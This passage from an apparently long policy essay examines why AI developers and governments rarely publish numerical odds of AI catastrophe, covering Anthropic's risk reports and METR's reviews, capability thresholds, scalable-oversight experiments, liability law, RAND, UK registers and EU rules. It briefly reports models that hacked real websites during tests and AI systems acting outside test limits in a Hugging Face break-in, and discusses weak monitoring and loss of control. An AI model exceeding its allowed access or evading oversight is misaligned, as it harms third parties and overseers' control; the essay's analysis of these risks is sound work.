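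Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. One of its evaluations had given models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

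The reason for the rating matters because if a model is safe only because it lacks ability, its successor may not be safe. As a reviewer, METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. They could agree with the word "low" without revealing whether they would have agreed on a number. If Anthropic had written 0.1%, they could have answered that 1% was closer, and readers would have seen how far apart the two estimates were.

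### Why safety frameworks use capability thresholds

A safety framework is a company's policy on how dangerous a model may become before the company needs stronger protections. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, instead of risk thresholds.

Companies find capability thresholds easier to use because they can test a model for an ability before anybody misuses it. For example, Anthropic has a test called CoBench, in which models try to find the causes of research problems that its staff have already solved. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. A capability threshold lets Anthropic make decisions without estimating how fast such a model would improve its successors, whether those successors would be misaligned, and whether anyone would stop them in time,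 which it would have to do to turn the score into a probability of catastrophe.

Even an AI model's abilities can be hard to measure, as a dispute over one of Anthropic's reports shows. In February the company rated the risk from AI that automates research as "very low", but METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support the rating. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

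The other dispute was over the threshold of doubled progress. The public version of the August report said that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic meant the threshold as an early warning, but they show that the public can learn very little about the odds from a threshold of this kind.

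Companies can change their thresholds too. Anthropic reworded two of them before the August report, and Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a harmless-looking model crosses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the company had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. A numerical limit would make such changes easier to see, since 1 in 10,000 means the same thing every year. But a company that wanted to release a model could then revise its estimate instead of its limit.

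### The case for a numerical limit

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies should set risk thresholds as well as capability thresholds. An ability matters only because of the harm it might lead to, so a company that sets a capability threshold has already made a judgment about risk, even if it never wrote that judgment down. In their example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

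They think such estimates are still too unreliable for companies to rely on directly. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then mostly test for those abilities. For example, the median expert in the biorisk survey expected AI that matched top virologists to raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. If a company allowed an increase of at most 0.1 points, the expected increase would be twelve times the limit. Even if the experts' estimate were ten times too high, the increase would still slightly exceed the limit without safeguards.

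This is a sensible use of a poor estimate, because the company only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the limit. The American nuclear regulator uses its safety goals in a similar way, alongside engineering judgment. Koessler and her colleagues add that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, and said it was not enough for them to feel good about it. He named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been more than about three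 in a million. Tegmark hoped that governments would find it easier to agree on safety rules if several companies published the number.

Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT tried a calculation of their own in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had AI models play four games in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and rated the players much as chess organisations do. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved spotting a deliberate flaw in computer code. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%.

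That figure requires several assumptions that the games can't test. A real superintelligence might be 100 or 2,000 points ahead of its supervisors, a single failure of supervision might or might not be fatal, and developers might use other protections at the same time. The atomic scientists had a much easier problem, because they could use known physics to calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who led their theoretical work, later said that a self-sustaining reaction had never been possible.

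Critics of such numbers also worry that a company could choose favourable assumptions, publish a tiny probability and cite it as proof of safety, much as officials used the reactor study's comparison with meteorites. Outside review would make that harder. Anthropic says it gives no figure in the part of its report on automated research because the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and its staff have no consensus on a specific one.

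This is a good reason not to announce a single figure for losing control of superintelligence, but a weaker reason not to publish estimates for smaller events in the near future. From the three incidents in 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, Anthropic could calculate a rate of about 1 in 47,000 and predict how often something similar would happen in the next six months. The rate might change with the next model and wouldn't give the odds of extinction, but outsiders could check the prediction to see whether the company understood its own systems.

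### Why the probabilities are missing

Companies might not publish a probability because they can't produce one, or because they fear lawsuits or public anger. Anthropic gives only the first reason in the report. That explains a lot, but not why the company publishes no range. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about its models' abilities, and it could also ask its safety researchers for their estimates and publish the lowest, median and highest, which would show how much they disagree.

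California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company's lawyers might advise against publishing a probability. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under ordinary American negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen. Courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

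Suppose that an OpenAI employee had written a memo before the attack with these invented figures:

- Chance that agents break out of a test: 5%
- Damage if they do: $200 million
- Cost of isolating the test properly: $2 million

The expected loss is $10 million, five times the cost of the precaution. California could use the memo to argue both that the company foresaw the danger and that it should have paid to prevent it. If the memo had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be only $20,000, and OpenAI could cite the memo in its defence if the estimate was honest and careful. A written estimate can therefore help or hurt a company in court, and the company can't know beforehand which it will do. The company also has to consider that Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for weighing risks against costs.

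California's AI safety law adds to the difficulty because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". A company that had written down a 5% chance of such a disaster would struggle to deny that it was foreseeable. Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that other legislation use a similar definition.

Fear of lawsuits can explain only part of why AI companies don't publish a probability. A warning without a number can also prove that a company foresaw a risk, and Anthropic told investors in writing that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. A number would mainly help a court decide whether the company had done enough about the risk. Keeping the number private also gives limited protection, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents. A company worried mostly about lawsuits would discourage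 its staff from writing estimates at all, which would be worse for safety than withholding them from the public. Whether any AI company has done this is conjecture.

Fear of outrage is probably the weakest explanation for the lack of a percentage. Anthropic was already rating risk in words in October 2025, almost a year before the uproar over Hubinger's post, though it might have anticipated such a reaction. A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw three weeks after his post still contained the warning about humanity, and Anthropic kept it in the public version. The warning did not frighten investors away. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, although its value later fell towards $1 trillion. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, but they wanted a ban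 on AI systems that build more powerful AI, not a different way of describing the risk. Nobody knows how investors or protesters would have reacted to a percentage.

Companies also withhold some information for commercial reasons. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a plausible reason to hide details of how the company trains its models, but a poor reason to hide an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since a rival could not build anything with the estimate.

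## How governments and international bodies handle the likelihood of AI catastrophe

As of early December 2026, no government or international body appears to have published its own probability of an AI catastrophe, though some have published other people's estimates or asked companies to make their own. In 2022, Congress ordered the US government to obtain expert estimates of the risk of global catastrophe, including from emerging technologies. The government therefore has less freedom than Anthropic, which could call a risk "low" without giving a number.

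### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to report on these risks and required a new report every ten years.

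Each report must contain separate expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of all the dangers combined over the next 30 years. It must also estimate each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition Congress did not attach to the combined estimate. The Secretary must explain anything that limits the government's ability to assess the risks.

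The department asked a research centre run by the policy institute RAND for help. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed published research on six threats without surveying experts themselves. Their list of tasks taken from the Act did not include the combined estimate, which the department, not RAND, is legally required to supply. In their summary, they say only that the overall risk has been growing and will probably continue to grow.

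They treated the six threats very differently. In this table, the last column converts their figures to the 30 years that Congress asked about:

| Threat | Likelihood reported | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Asteroid about 300 m wide | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Not stated |
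| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Not stated |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Not stated |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Not stated |

Willis and colleagues preferred to describe how each disaster might unfold, step by step, rather than focus on its probability, because this shows which steps people understand and where they could intervene. They would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including a careful survey of experts, because evidence is thin for many of these threats and AI is entirely new. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed.

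The researchers use "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the causes fit together, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three problems apply to AI. The first two also apply to nuclear war, but the researchers still printed a full table of other people's estimates for it. One came from the mathematician Martin Hellman, who put the yearly chance of nuclear war at about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that range becomes 9% to 60%.

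The chapter on AI also reports estimates, including the 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Similar surveys in 2019 and 2022 gave 2% and 5%. In another study, 80 participants gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. This looks like the 2022 forecasting tournament, which had 80 experts. If so, RAND's researchers left out the tournament's superforecasters, who were much less worried, although they reported both groups' answers about nuclear war. Willis and colleagues describe the surveys as showing how AI researchers see the risk, and do not endorse the figures.

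The researchers were less cautious in words, writing that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years and that such scenarios remained thought exercises. A reader could easily take this to mean that the probability was low, though the researchers had just called it deeply uncertain. The comment about thought exercises has also become harder to defend since the break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI systems acted outside the limits of a test, although that was very far from a takeover.

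The uncertainty also affected the researchers' advice. For each threat, they listed ways to prevent it, limit the damage and recover. They suggested food stockpiles for a nuclear war and evacuation for a volcano, but for AI they wrote that recovery planning was "not applicable" because nobody knew how the disaster would happen. This doesn't follow from their own account, in which AI mainly makes existing dangers such as wars and pandemics worse. Stockpiles of food and medicine would help after a pandemic whether or not somebody had used AI to design the virus.

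### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government publishes odds for most of the emergencies it plans for. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks, from floods to attacks on satellites. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score likelihood in five bands. They judge accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious acts over two years because those threats change faster. The yearly chances in this table are worked out from the bands:

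| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, natural hazard or accident | Yearly chance, malicious act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 6% | Above 13% |

Two risks with the same score can therefore have quite different chances of occurring in a given year. But the bands avoid false precision and are narrow enough to distinguish a rare disaster from a likely one.

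In the register, a pandemic from an unknown disease scores 4 for likelihood and has a "catastrophic" impact, with officials assuming that up to half the population could fall ill. They can score its likelihood without knowing the disease because they can count earlier pandemics. There have been five respiratory pandemics since 1918, including Covid-19. At that rate, the chance of another starting within five years is about 21%, although most of the five were much milder than the one in the register. RAND's researchers gave no figure for pandemics, so what governments publish depends on their methods as well as on the danger.

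AI has no score of its own in the UK government's risk register. The 2023 register described AI's implications as both chronic and acute, according to the news site Tech Monitor. The government now classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 such risks. Traditional probability-based assessments are less effective for these risks, according to the analysis, because of their "systemic and enduring nature". Officials held workshops about possible futures instead. They still consider how AI affects the emergencies in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

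That is a good reason not to give a probability for AI's gradual effects on jobs or public debate, but a weaker reason not to give one for sudden disasters. The UK government defines acute risks as discrete events that require an emergency response, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked the power grid would fit that definition. If officials added such a scenario, they would have to decide whether the AI counted as malicious, because that determines whether they judge the risk over two years or five. They also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so they might still exclude human extinction.

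In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked the Cabinet Office to include loss-of-control scenarios in the next national register. This was close to a request for odds, because nearly everything in the register's main list has a likelihood score. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not say yes or no. He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's separate AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios. He had explained in an earlier answer, *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), that the national register focuses on emergencies expected within two to five years.

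Officials began the AI Risk Register in 2023. In a 2024 answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the technology department said it would start publishing the register that spring. After a change of government, Lord Vallance wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024) that ministers were considering "how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Neither his answer nor Jarvis's mentions a published version or any odds.

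### An international report without odds

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to the climate panel's assessments. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by the security association ASIS International. The report says that existing systems show early signs of the necessary abilities but not enough of them to cause such a disaster. It gives no probability of its own, but it reports that some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention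 because it would be so severe.

This is an honest way to say that the experts disagree about whether the scenario is possible, but a poor way to show how much they disagree. A chart of their estimates would have shown that, and the report could have explained the usual problems with such surveys.

The experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report had the final say on its text, so governments could not have kept odds out of it by refusing to approve them. More than 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs governments to approve its summaries, and in 1995 government delegates rejected the one its economists had written. The AI report's writers are freer to publish an unwelcome figure, but governments are also less committed to its findings.

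### Deaths and dollars in law

Lawmakers who regulate AI companies must decide which dangers the rules cover. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a safety law for companies that train the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
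- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but they do not have to give a probability in either.

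Dividing the $1 billion in California's law by its 50 people gives $20 million a person, about twice what American agencies usually pay to prevent a death. There is no sign that this figure drew a protest, probably in part because the law doesn't trade lives for money. Either kind of loss is enough to make a risk catastrophic, and the state never uses the $20 million to decide whose life is worth saving. In 2003, by contrast, the environmental agency's discount reduced the apparent benefit of protecting older people. Few people may have noticed California's numbers, so the lack of protest is only weak evidence that the public accepts them.

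An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill caused a fierce argument in 2024, but its opponents mostly objected to the legal liability it would create, its effect on freely downloadable models, and its focus on model size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them.

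The European Union comes closer to asking for odds. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how makers of the most powerful general-purpose models can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

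But they can do so in words. The code accepts a score such as "moderate" or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", as well as a numerical range. A company must also set risk tiers based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must then explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. So the company both estimates the risk and proposes how much is acceptable, though the European Commission's AI Office can examine its reasoning.

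The AI Office receives the full reports, while the public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. European officials could therefore hold numerical estimates that the public has not seen. Meta, the code's best-known critic, refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Those objections concerned the burden on companies rather than the practice of estimating the odds of a disaster.

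### Reasons on the record

None of these official documents cites fear of public anger as the reason for omitting a probability. RAND's researchers blamed inadequate evidence, and British officials said the usual method did not suit chronic risks. The British government also withholds some highly sensitive risks for security reasons. An earlier edition of the register gave no likelihood scores for attacks on Britain or its allies, which the magazine Professional Security considered understandable in an unclassified document.

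The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, showed concern about public reaction when he said he would choose his words about AI carefully because of "hype and scaremongering", according to the House of Lords Library. He still warned that future AI systems might evade human control. According to Westminster Brief, a speaker in the Lords quoted that warning in January 2026, along with the AI Security Institute's comment that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". These officials were willing to alarm people in words, and nothing suggests that they had a probability estimate and withheld it.

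These documents also do not record anyone saying that a government has no right to estimate the danger. An elected Congress asked for the American estimates, so they have a stronger claim to legitimacy than a company's estimate of a risk it creates.

### The case for leaving out the number

The best argument against governments publishing odds is that people may trust an official number more than its evidence justifies. If ministers announced a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, newspapers would report it as a finding, even if it were only the median answer to a survey. Officials might then have to change it to 1% or 15% without any new observation to explain why. By contrast, when NASA's odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose and fell, astronomers could point to better measurements of its path.

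An official probability of AI catastrophe would also include the government's forecast of how well its own ministers will regulate AI. A range wide enough to cover all reasonable opinion may be useless. Few planners could make much use of RAND's range for nuclear war, which runs from almost nothing to more than 80%.

Some scholars think that analysts give up too early on estimating the odds of catastrophe. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews methods including opinion polls, simple models and the fault trees that reactor engineers use, and concludes that researchers should use them more widely despite their limits. That seems right for parts of the AI problem, such as the chance that a test system gets onto the internet. But a fault tree for human extinction would need many probabilities that nobody can measure.

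### The case for publishing one

Numbers make it easier to hold officials to account. In March 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). Members can't tell from this whether ministers have changed their minds since the last answer. If officials published a likelihood score of 2 and later raised it to 3, members could ask why.

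Governments also have to divide money between dangers, whether or not they publish a comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which argued for the 2022 legislation, compared the $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 to the United States with the $65 billion the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic. At those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. An official could not make even this rough calculation for AI without some idea of how likely a disaster is and how much the spending would reduce that chance.

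Britain's likelihood bands are a reasonable compromise for near-term disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, which would score 2 on the British scale. The figure was 0.08% assuming slow progress, which would score 1, and 1% assuming rapid progress, on the border between 2 and 3. Officials could therefore show the main disagreement without choosing an exact number. Smaller disasters that would still count as catastrophic for Britain are more likely, so they might deserve a higher score.

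If AI scored low on the register, planners might neglect it, even though the same experts think the danger grows after 2030. Officials would need to publish, beside the score, how confident they were in it and how soon it might change. Willis and colleagues warn readers not to treat low confidence as low probability, which would be an easy mistake to make with AI.
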